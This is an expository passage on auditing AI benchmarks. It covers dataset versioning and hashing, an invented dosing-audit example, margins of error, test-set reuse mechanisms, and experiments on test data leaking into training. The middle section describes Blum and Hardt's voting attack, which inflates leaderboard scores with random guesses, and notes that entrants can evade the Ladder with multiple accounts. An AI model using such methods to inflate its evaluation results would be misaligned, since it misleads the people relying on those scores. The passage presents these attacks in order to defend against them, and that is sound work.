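The Network wants evaluators to label every version of an evaluation, for instance with semantic versioning, a software convention that uses three numbers. Starting from 1.0.0, a significant design change gives 2.0.0, an addition or adjustment gives 1.1.0, and a bug fix gives 1.0.1. Readers can then trace a score to the version that produced it. The Network's document does not cover content hashes, corrected items or the retirement of a test, so auditors have to borrow these practices from elsewhere, mainly software.

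A label proves little by itself, because anyone can edit a file and forget to change the label. An auditor can detect such edits with a content hash, a 64-character code that she gets by running the data file through a standard function such as SHA-256. She copies the code into her record, and a second auditor computes the code for his own copy of the file. If the codes match, the files are for all practical purposes identical, because changing even a single comma produces a code that looks completely unrelated. If the hiring firm replaced some of its test applications, the new file's hash would not match the one on record.

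A file's hash also changes if someone saves the file with different line endings or reorders the items, even though the questions are the same. The auditor should therefore set a standard format and item order before computing the hash. A separate hash for each item is also useful for finding which items changed, since the hash of the whole file shows only that something did.

An auditor can also use a hash to commit to a secret test. She publishes the hash beforehand and later shows the file to a regulator, who can confirm that she did not swap questions after seeing the answers. If she hashes short items individually, an outsider could guess an item's wording, hash the guess and see whether it matches. The auditor can prevent this by adding a long secret random string to each item before hashing it.

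Other identifiers in the record don't always establish exactly what was tested. The code commit doesn't identify the data if the harness downloads the benchmark from a website for each run, so the same commit may run different questions in March and in June. An auditor who reaches a model through the developer's interface can't hash the model, so she has to trust the version name.

When an auditor corrects an item, the change list should record the old and new text, the reason, the date, who made the decision and how the error was found. If she rechecks only the questions that a model failed, she will find answer-key errors that lowered its score but none that raised it, so her corrections can only raise the score. To avoid this bias, she can recheck every item or a random sample.

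Errors in answer keys can distort some measures more than others. The Princeton researchers measured whether AI agents can predict their own failures. They found that an agent looked overconfident when it was sure of a correct solution that was marked wrong because of an error in the key. After they removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, almost all agents scored better on this measure.

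How an auditor updates old scores after correcting a test depends on what was corrected. If only the answer key was wrong, she can regrade the saved answers without running the model again. If the wording of a question changed, she has to run the same model version on the new wording. If that version is no longer available, she can leave the question out and compare models on the rest. In each case, the old score stays in the record under its old version number. These corrections require item-level logs, because a total score alone doesn't show how the model did on each question.

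An auditor also needs a rule for when to retire a test. A saturated benchmark can no longer rank strong models, but it may still work as a minimum check, since a new release that falls from 99% to 91% probably has a fault. A leak is more serious, and the auditor should stop using the test for any model trained after it, though scores from earlier models remain usable. Items can also go out of date, as when a medical guideline changes. The auditor should keep the file and hash of a retired test so that others can check the old results.

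### An invented record, before and after a correction

The following audit is invented. A hospital group wants to know whether its pharmacists can use a language model, Model M, to look up drug doses, and it sets a pass mark of 90%. The auditor chooses DoseTest, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with numerical answers. She plans to compare only three prompts, so she follows the Network's footnote and keeps 800 of the questions for the score.

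In March the auditor reports 89.2%, a failing score. In May a pharmacist rechecks all 800 scored items and finds nine wrong answer keys and three questions that leave out the patient's weight. In June the auditor corrects these twelve items and updates her record.

| Field | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Does Model M give correct doses? Pass mark 90% | Same |
| Model version | M, release of 2 February | Same |
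| Provider | The developer's own interface | Same |
| Dataset version | DoseTest 1.0.0 | DoseTest 1.1.0 |
| Content hash (shortened) | 7c1e…f804 | b29a…33d7 |
| Split | 5 exploratory, 195 tuning, 800 scored | Same |
| Code commit | 4f9c2ab | Same |
| Settings | Prompt B, no web access, five attempts per item | Same |
| Grader | Program that accepts answers within 2% of the key | Same |
| Answers | 4,000, from 9 March | 3,985 from 9 March, 15 from 4 June |
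| Changes to the data | None | 9 keys corrected, 3 questions reworded |
| Correct answers | 3,568 (89.2%) | 3,607 (90.2%) |
| Verdict | Fail | Pass |

The twelve items account for 60 of the 4,000 answers. The auditor regrades the 45 saved answers to the nine items with wrong keys, and the number correct rises from 6 to 38. She then puts the three reworded questions to the model again, five times each, and it gets 12 of 15 right instead of 5. Together, the two corrections add 39 correct answers and change the model's result from a fail to a pass.

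Under the Network's scheme, a wrong key is a bug, so correcting the nine keys alone would have produced version 1.0.1. It would also have raised the score to exactly 90.0%, enough to pass. Even the smallest step in the version number can therefore reverse a verdict. This is partly because both scores are close to the pass mark. With 800 items, chance in the selection of questions could move the score by about two points either way, so neither result shows that Model M is really above or below 90%.

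Some comparisons stop being valid. Suppose another auditor tested Model N on version 1.0.0 last autumn, reported 89.9% and kept only the total. On that version, Model N still leads Model M, which scored 89.2%, but the hospital can't compare Model N's score with Model M's new 90.2%. The 60 affected answers make up 1.5% of the test and can't be rescored, so Model N's corrected score could be anywhere from 88.4% to 91.4%.

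The hospital's pharmacists also took the test and scored 93% on version 1.0.0. If the hospital kept their answer sheets, the auditor can regrade the nine questions that had wrong answer keys, drop the three reworded questions and compare the pharmacists with Model M on the remaining 797. If the hospital kept only the average score, the pharmacists would have to retake at least part of the test.

All twelve faults happened to be in the scored part. If some had been among the tuning items, the auditor would also have had to check that prompt B was still the best of the three. Once she has read the scored items to correct them, she can't write a better prompt and report a new score on the same 800 items.

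### One protocol for every model, or the best prompt for each

The auditor chose prompt B because it worked best for Model M. If she tests Model N, she can use prompt B again or look for the one that works best for Model N.

A common protocol makes the comparison easier to defend. Both models get the same questions in the same words, so the auditor can't favour one of them, deliberately or not, by working harder on its prompt. A common protocol also costs less, and a second auditor can repeat the test without making any judgements of her own.

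But a shared prompt isn't necessarily neutral. Prompt B was chosen based on Model M's answers, and Model N may misread its format or refuse questions that it would answer if they were worded differently. The Network points out that evaluators learn little about a model's abilities from a prompt that doesn't suit it. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where an underestimate is the worse error because a criminal who wants the model's help will try other prompts if the first one fails.

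According to Princeton's comment, the NIST draft's principles for designing a protocol are comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. An auditor who optimises the prompt for each model makes the results somewhat less comparable.

The Network compromises by treating scoring and generation separately. Evaluators should use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. How far they standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. The hospital wants to know how Model M will perform when busy pharmacists type their own questions, so the auditor should use prompts like theirs. If a government wants to know the most a model could help an attacker, its auditors should adapt the prompts to each model.

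This division is reasonable, but it leaves two problems. First, if an auditor spends three days on prompts for Model M and an hour on those for Model N, the scores will partly reflect that difference in effort. She could give each model the same number of prompts and the same tuning items, and report the score for a common prompt alongside each model's best score. Second, scoring and generation aren't fully separate. A grading program that looks for a number on the last line will mark a correct dose as wrong if the model adds a safety warning below it, so a shared scoring rule can penalise a model for its style.

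The Princeton researchers asked NIST to make reliability a fifth design principle. Evaluators would repeat each task, reword the instructions without changing their meaning, and report how much the results vary. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They found that accuracy had risen steadily in models released from early 2024 to late 2025, while reliability had improved only slightly.

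Repeated runs can show differences in consistency between agents with the same average score. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks in five separate runs and complete an average of 70 per run. One always fails the same 30 tasks, so it completes the same 70 tasks in all five runs. The other has a 70% chance of completing each task in each run, so it completes only about 17 of the same tasks in all five runs (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A company could avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it fails, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

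In its other work, NIST has favoured tests that each organisation designs for itself. In August 2026 it published a draft, AI 200-2, which it announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The framework gives organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives. It is meant to let them avoid one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST's 2025 outline for a testing standard, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, put specific methods in an appendix because they were diverse and in some cases immature.

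A commentator in Corporate Compliance Insights welcomed the 2026 framework, arguing that once a procedure becomes standard, organisations get good at proving they completed it, whether or not they assessed the right risk. But if every organisation designs its own assessment, outsiders can't easily compare the results, and a developer can design the test around its product's strengths.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that rigid standards can turn an audit into box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a favourable auditor. They propose a standard process, from scoping to reporting, within which auditors choose their own methods, metrics and success criteria. Auditors could also widen the scope during the audit, because important problems may emerge only after it has begun.

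Brundage and colleagues want an auditor who uses this freedom to document her procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning well enough for another auditor or an oversight body to reproduce the approach and verify the results. They also recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor files her questions, metrics and criteria before she knows any results. The hospital's auditor would register that she will compare three prompts on 195 items and use the best one. She could still investigate something unexpected, as long as she labels it as a later addition.

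Pre-registration seems more useful for audits than a universal prompt. It lets the auditor choose a test that suits the system, but stops her from changing the test because she dislikes the result. It works only if she files the plan with someone else, such as a regulator, who can later confirm that she didn't change it.

Brundage and colleagues expect other auditors to reach similar conclusions only if they have the unredacted report and the same access, and they exempt techniques unique to the first auditor. This exemption could become a loophole, because an auditor who calls her prompts proprietary prevents others from checking her most important choices. It would be better for her to disclose the prompts in confidence to the oversight body.

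They also want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. In the dosing audit, the June verdict would apply to the 2 February release, used through the developer's own interface with web access off. If the developer replaced that release in July, the hospital would no longer have a valid result, even if the new model kept the same name.

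## What statistical theory says about test size and repeated use

The invented dosing audit went from a fail to a pass when the score changed by one percentage point, but chance in the selection of questions could have moved the score by two. For most tests, a short formula gives the amount a score can be expected to vary for this reason. The formula holds only if the developer hasn't used earlier scores on the same questions to improve the model. Separate theory covers cases where the developer has.

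### The margin of error on a score

Suppose the n items of a benchmark are independent random draws from a large population of possible items, and the model would answer a proportion p of that population correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the number of right answers has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n², or p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this variance, √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of samples, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of p.

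For a proportion of p = 0.8 measured on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.16/500), or 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about ±3.5 points. If the auditor uses 375 of the items to tune her prompts and keeps 125 for the final score, the margin doubles to about ±7 points.

| Scored items (p = 0.8) | 95% margin on one score | 95% limit on the gap between two auditors with separate items |
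|---|---|---|
| 125 | ±7.0 points | 9.9 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | ±1.8 | 2.5 |
| 8,000 | ±0.9 | 1.2 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items, and a margin of ±1 point would take about 6,100.

The formula works badly for rare failures. If a model gives 8 harmful answers to 400 requests, exact methods put the true rate between about 0.9% and 3.9%, a range that isn't symmetric around the measured 2%. If it gives none, the formula produces a margin of zero, even though the model could still fail on other requests. A model with a true failure rate of 0.75% would have no failures in 400 requests about one time in twenty, so an auditor who finds none should report "probably below 0.75%" rather than "0%".

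The difference between two groups' scores is noisier than either score alone. The hiring classifier's ten-point gap in wrongful rejections was measured on 200 qualified men and 200 qualified women, which gives it a margin of error of almost eight points either way. A second auditor with 400 new qualified applicants could find a four-point gap without contradicting the first.

Test items are often not independent. Suppose 500 questions come in 100 groups of five, with each group about one text. A model that misreads a text may get all five questions wrong. If the correlation within groups is 0.5, the 500 questions carry about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the margin of error is ±6 points.

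### Separate items or shared items

When two auditors each draw their own 500 items and test the same model, each score has a variance of 0.16/500, and the difference between the scores has twice that variance. The standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 5 points. One auditor could report 82% and the other 77.5% even if neither made a mistake.

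If both auditors use the same 500 items, the choice of items affects both scores equally, so any difference between the scores must come from the model's own randomness or from the protocol, such as a different prompt or grader. Shared items are therefore better for checking whether a procedure is reproducible. They don't make either score more accurate, because if the 500 items happen to be easier than average, both auditors will report scores that are too high.

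Testing two models on the same items also helps an auditor compare them. The variance of the difference between their scores is Var[A] + Var[B] − 2Cov[A,B], where the covariance is large if both models tend to fail the same items. The documentation of tidyverse, a family of statistical software packages, warns that an analyst who ignores the covariance may miss a real difference. If Model A scores 80% and Model B 77% on the same 500 items, treating the results as separate samples gives the three-point lead a margin of ±5.1 points, so it could easily be luck. But if the models disagree on only 45 items, of which A gets 30 right and B gets 15, accounting for the covariance reduces the margin to ±2.6 points, and A is probably the better model.

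Even a paired test often can't show a significant difference between the top entries in a competition. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) applied one to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. They compared the top entry on the public ranking with the next nine, using 8,400 photos not used for that ranking. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the eighth- and ninth-place entries differed significantly from the top entry.

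### Accuracy on these questions or on others like them

An auditor who reports "80%, plus or minus 3.5 points" on a 500-question test is estimating the model's accuracy on all the questions she might have drawn, perhaps without noticing. If she only wants to know how the model does on these 500 questions, luck in drawing them is irrelevant. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

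The margins of error for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy differ most when a model answers consistently. If a model always gets the same 400 of 500 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no margin of error, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by ±3.5 percentage points. Running the test five times would not reduce that uncertainty. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, one run leaves a margin of ±3.5 points on both quantities, and five runs cut both to about ±1.6. Most models fall between these two cases.

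Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a regression method that is common in other fields but rare among AI evaluators. In a simple version, the log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The difficulties follow a bell curve, and the software estimates its width from the data. When an analyst fits many language models together, all their answers help estimate each question's difficulty. The analyst then averages a language model's chance of a right answer over the whole curve, including difficulties that no question in the benchmark has.

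The researchers tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. All the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The simple formula gave the widest intervals, proper use of repeated trials of each question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula's intervals were much too wide. Some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so there can be good evidence that A beat B on this test without good evidence that A is better at such questions.

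The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Some of the models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other of judgements on whether an argument is valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions. An auditor who wants a tighter estimate for the table task needs more questions, while repeated runs would help more on the logic task.

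Anthropic's 2024 paper on error bars gives a simple formula for the standard errors of proportions. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk on the same problem, calls the paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" and points out that generalized linear models are half a century old.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve, though NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check them. The intervals are also less useful to an auditor who has answers from only one system, since she can't use other models' answers to estimate how difficult the questions are. She could estimate this from earlier auditors' item-level results if those had been published.

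Most audits need generalized accuracy. A hospital, for example, cares about next month's dosing questions, not the 800 in the test. But benchmark authors rarely draw items at random from a larger set. They write them or collect them from exams, which makes it hard to define the "similar questions" to which the result applies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* adds that larger item pools and tighter intervals reduce the error on the benchmark's own distribution but do not show whether the score reflects a broader ability. If the auditor's prompt lowers the model's score by four points, a test of 50,000 items will give a precise figure that is four points too low.

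### Why a test set wears out

Suppose a developer builds k models without using the test items or seeing any scores, and then tests them all on the same n items. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any one model's score is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by that much is at most k times as large. Solving for ε shows that the worst error grows at most roughly like √(log k / n), so it increases very slowly as more models are tested.

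That argument fails if the developer sees each score before choosing its next model, because the later models then depend on the test items. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on a test that has yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits k lists of random guesses and sees their scores. By luck, about half the lists score above 50%. The attacker keeps those lists and takes a majority vote on each item. The vote combines their small advantages, so its score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n), where n is the number of test items, even though its true accuracy is still 50%.

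The table gives a rough calculation for 4,000 items.

| Models submitted | Worst error if all are fixed beforehand (95% limit) | Typical inflation from the voting attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 11 |
| 4,000 | 3.9 | 21 |

Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. Kaggle's method at the time reported scores to five decimal places. Under that method, the vote's public score was strongly inflated, but the vote did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

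Few developers submit random guesses. But a developer that keeps every change that raised its score and drops every one that lowered it is also selecting partly on luck, though usually much less efficiently than by random guessing.

### The reusable holdout

One remedy is to give developers less information per query. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the test set (the "holdout"). It works as follows:

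1. The developer builds a model with the training set, which it can see in full, and asks for the model's accuracy.
2. The software calculates the accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one point, the software returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two figures are close.
4. If they differ by more, the software returns the holdout accuracy plus a little random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
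5. When the budget reaches zero, the software stops answering.

The software also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out its exact value. The noise gives the procedure differential privacy, which means changing any single record in the holdout would barely change the probability of any answer. A developer that can hardly detect the effect of one record can't fit its model to individual records. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) stresses that users don't need to understand differential privacy, since they ask for scores as they would with an ordinary test set.

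Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer stays within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out. Only overfitted models use up the budget. The number of holdout items required grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, so developers can make a number of queries exponential in the size of the holdout, as long as few of their models overfit.

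The training accuracy serves only as a first guess, and the theorem holds for a guess from any source. This matters for language models, whose developers may have no training set that resembles the test. An auditor could ask the developer to predict the model's score, confirm the prediction if it is close, and otherwise release a corrected score with noise added.

The theorem's constants are large, however. For 1,000 queries, a budget of ten corrections, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, it requires roughly 70 million test items. The proof covers the worst case, and an auditor would need far fewer in practice, but the theorem doesn't show how many.

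### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is simpler because a ranking depends only on each entrant's best score. The Ladder compares each new submission with the entrant's previous best. If the new score is better by at least a set step, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step and publishes it. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, and the entrant learns only that the change wasn't a clear improvement.

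With steps of five points, the published score can rise only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many models the entrant submits. The entire history of feedback therefore fits in a limited number of bits, which limits how many different models the entrant could have built in response. Blum and Hardt apply the argument for fixed models to this limited set and show that, for any number of submissions and any strategy, the error of the best published score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). They also prove that no method can do better than about √(log k / n).

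Because the guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, halving it takes about eight times as many items, compared with four for an ordinary sample. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, used a randomised version to improve the rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), which lowers the factor to between five and six. For 4,000 items, 1,000 submissions and steps of five points, the original theorem guarantees only that the error is no more than about 23 points, which is too loose to be useful to an auditor.

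The mechanism performed far better than that in practice. A Ladder that sets its own step size showed only a small bias under an adapted version of the voting attack on 4,000 labels. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from the photo contest, and the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. The replay shows that the Ladder does little harm, but the evidence that it helps comes from the attack, because the contest had shown little overfitting to begin with.

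Entrants can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts, since each account has its own history. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for the same guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An auditor who lets a developer test twenty private variants as separate products would therefore need about twenty times as many items.

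Blum and Hardt suggest that developers' own restraint may explain why repeated testing often does less damage than the theory allows. A developer that uses the test score only to check whether its latest model clearly beats the last one is in effect applying the Ladder to itself. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle contests.

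### Items that enter the training data

Both theorems assume that the test items are independent draws from one unchanging population and that the developer learns the hidden answers only through the scores it receives. Contamination breaks the second assumption before the first query. A model that has memorised all 500 items and their answers will score 100% at the first attempt, and the Ladder will publish this as a large improvement. Thresholdout adds a little noise at most, and it deducts nothing from the budget if the model also scores close to 100% on the training set.

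The two mechanisms restrict what a developer can learn from scores, but not what it can learn from test items that pass through its own interface. Hiding the answers, as Kaggle does, offers limited protection here, because a developer could pay experts to answer the questions. Keeping the items secret requires separate measures, and the theorems don't cover whether the secrecy is worthwhile.

### Hardt's case for rankings over scores

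Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems who worked on both mechanisms, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not their individual scores. In an essay of the same name for the institute, he writes that statistical theory required researchers to lock test sets in a vault, but they put them on the internet instead. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they drove progress anyway. Rankings of image classifiers largely stayed the same from one dataset to another, but their accuracy figures changed even between similar datasets.

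This is awkward for auditors, who mostly need absolute figures. On Hardt's account, figures like a 90% pass mark or a 2% failure rate don't carry over to new data. An auditor can more reliably report that a new release does worse than the old one on the same items.

Hardt thinks even rankings are less reliable for language models, because nobody outside the developer knows what they were trained on, and a worse model may rank higher because it was better prepared for the test. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. That could work for comparing abilities, but it requires permission to train the model, and the auditor would then be testing a different model from the one on sale. It would make little sense for the 400 harmful requests, since further training may change the refusals she wants to measure.

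Hardt compares benchmarks that combine many tasks to elections in which each task votes on the order of the models, and reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks of this kind can change the order of the top models. An auditor who reports a combined rank should therefore fix the list of models in advance, or report each task separately.

An auditor can have a model grade thousands of answers and use a few hundred human verdicts to correct the grader's bias. But when the tested model is at least as good as the grader, Hardt writes, even the best correction improves the estimate no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would. With 500 human verdicts and an accuracy of 80%, that would narrow the margin of error from ±3.5 points to ±2.5 at best.

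Auditors face a similar choice about how to spend a budget for human labels. According to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a research group's page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, collecting only one label per item is best for benchmarking when annotators are unreliable. An auditor who can afford 1,500 labels should therefore label 1,500 items once each rather than 500 items three times. This advice suits rankings, because random labelling errors tend to affect all the models alike. It is riskier for estimating a failure rate, because the errors shift the rate itself and labelling more items won't remove the shift.

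## Experiments on test data that leaked into training

Researchers have used two methods to measure how much a score rises when test items enter the training data, which the theory of repeated testing does not estimate. Some deliberately leak test items into training in known amounts, then compare the model's score on those items with its score on items they kept out. This measures the causal effect of the leak, but only for fairly small models. Others write or collect a new test that resembles an old one as closely as possible and check whether models do worse on it. This works for any model, including commercial ones, but a lower score may only mean that the new test is harder.

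### Known doses of test items

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, held out 10,000, and scattered the rest through the training text, repeating each one between 4 and 144 times. The models in the table were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently.

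| Parameters | Accuracy on questions kept out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Adding four copies of the test data to the training data raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the two largest models' scores by almost 16. With 144 copies, the ten-point difference between the smallest and largest models disappeared. In preliminary runs, a single copy often added only one or two points, about as much as scores could vary by chance.

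Training on more clean text weakens the effect of leaked questions. Twelve copies of a question gave the 124-million-parameter model an 18-point advantage when it trained on twice the standard amount of text, but no detectable advantage when it trained on fifteen times that standard amount. Bordt and colleagues then leaked the questions during one early stretch of training and continued training on fresh text. After five times the standard amount of additional text, even questions with 144 copies gave no measurable advantage. *Train Once, Answer All*, a 2025 replication, found less complete forgetting, with the advantage from 144 copies still statistically significant after the same amount of further training.

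The largest model in these experiments was OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version and trained it on four benchmarks, four times each, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. They then ran 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the gain disappeared. The model kept a gain of about two points on two of the benchmarks and no significant gain on the other two.

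Developers now usually train far beyond the standard amount, so one accidental copy of a test question early in training probably does little harm. Popular benchmarks are a bigger problem because people copy them all over the web. In the experiments, questions spread evenly through training had the strongest effect, stronger than questions concentrated near the end.

Contamination affects tests with written answers differently. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, but at around 100 copies they jumped to the top of the scale. The models were reciting memorized answers, and when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy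 fell back to roughly zero, the same as for uncontaminated models.

Recitation was also easy to disrupt. Raising the randomness setting from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of about two in models with little contamination and up to forty in heavily contaminated ones. Fine-tuning (a shorter, later round of training) on MATH's separate training problems improved predictions of the test solutions in models that had seen fewer than ten copies of them, but worsened predictions in models that had seen more.

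Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a widely used harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of about 70%. That grading error is larger than most of the contamination effects in this section, and an auditor can find it in minutes by submitting the answer key as a model's answers.

### Reworded copies

A 7-billion-parameter model can learn more than the answer from a leaked test item. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Some copies were exact, and others were "semantic duplicates", which look different but teach the model enough to solve the original.

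| Benchmark | Copies | Gain on the leaked half | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | Exact | 22 points | 21 points |
| MuSR | Reworded | 20–22 | 20–22 |
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | Exact | 17 | 2 |
| MBPP | Reworded | 9 | 7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | Exact | 12 | 7 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | −9 to 2 | −9 to 0 |

On MuSR, Olmo 3 improved just as much on stories it had never seen. Whether that counts as inflation depends on whether it became better at reasoning or only at MuSR. Its accuracy on a second set of detective stories stayed flat, but it was close to guessing on those from the start, so they were a poor control. On MBPP, the reworded copies also raised the score on a different programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks like real learning. The results are harder to interpret because Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model,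 wrote the worked solutions for the training copies, and Olmo 3 may have learned some of Claude's methods.

The researchers also tried what they considered a realistic dose, four reworded copies of each leaked item among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than versions trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse. The dose is also debatable because it came from a count of MBPP duplicates. Simple Python exercises like those in MBPP are common online, whereas the team found no MuSR duplicates in the training data it searched.

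These results limit what Schaeffer and colleagues' rewording test can prove. Their small models could do almost no mathematics, so they could learn only the text of a leaked solution. A larger model may also learn the method, and then its score will stay inflated after the wording changes.

### New twins of old tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built the best-known matching test sets before language models became the main concern. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they repeated the original collection procedures for two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost ten years, gathering 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They then tested a decade's worth of classifiers, which scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images than on the originals, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

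The drop has three possible sources: chance in drawing the new images, a difference in difficulty between the two sets, and adaptive overfitting, in which developers tuned their models using scores on the old test images. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared older and later models. Later models came from longer tuning against the same images, so under adaptive overfitting they should lose the most, and some should score below older models on the new images.

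The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better ones lost slightly less accuracy. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was about 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model at 70% on the old test would get 57.5% on the new one, and a model at 80% would get 68.6%. The ten-point gap between these models grows to eleven on the new images, which is hard to explain if developers had merely fitted the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost recover the old scores by choosing the easiest candidate images.

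Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the extra difficulty to how Recht's group had matched the images, which was by how often paid workers agreed that a picture showed its label. With only a few workers per picture, some ambiguous images got high agreement by luck and entered the new set. Engstrom and colleagues measured agreement again and corrected for this bias, which left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. An auditor who collects new applications to check the hiring classifier could make the same mistake if she selects them by a noisy measure of quality.

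Kaggle's contests avoid the problem of one test set being harder than another because the platform splits each contest's test data at random into a public part, used for the running ranking, and a private part, used to pick the winner. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores across 120 contests. In all but one of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, private scores closely followed public ones, and even among top entries the likely overfitting was typically under one percentage point. The exceptions included a contest with only 90 public test items and another whose data came from seven people. This is good evidence about the effect of feedback from scores, but it has no bearing on leaked test data because contestants never had the answers to the test items.

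For language models the model study is GSM1k, a twin of GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems without any help from AI, and took unusual care over difficulty:

- They matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.
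- People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved 4.4 new problems on average and 4.1 old ones.
- Two language models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both.

The worst models scored 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest commercial ones showed almost no drop. Unlike the ImageNet drop, this one was uneven. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size scored lower, and models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to drop more. This pattern suggests that test items had leaked into training. But Phi-2, which dropped 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems, so memorisation explained only a small part of its score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had also seen GSM8k but were good enough to solve the new problems anyway.

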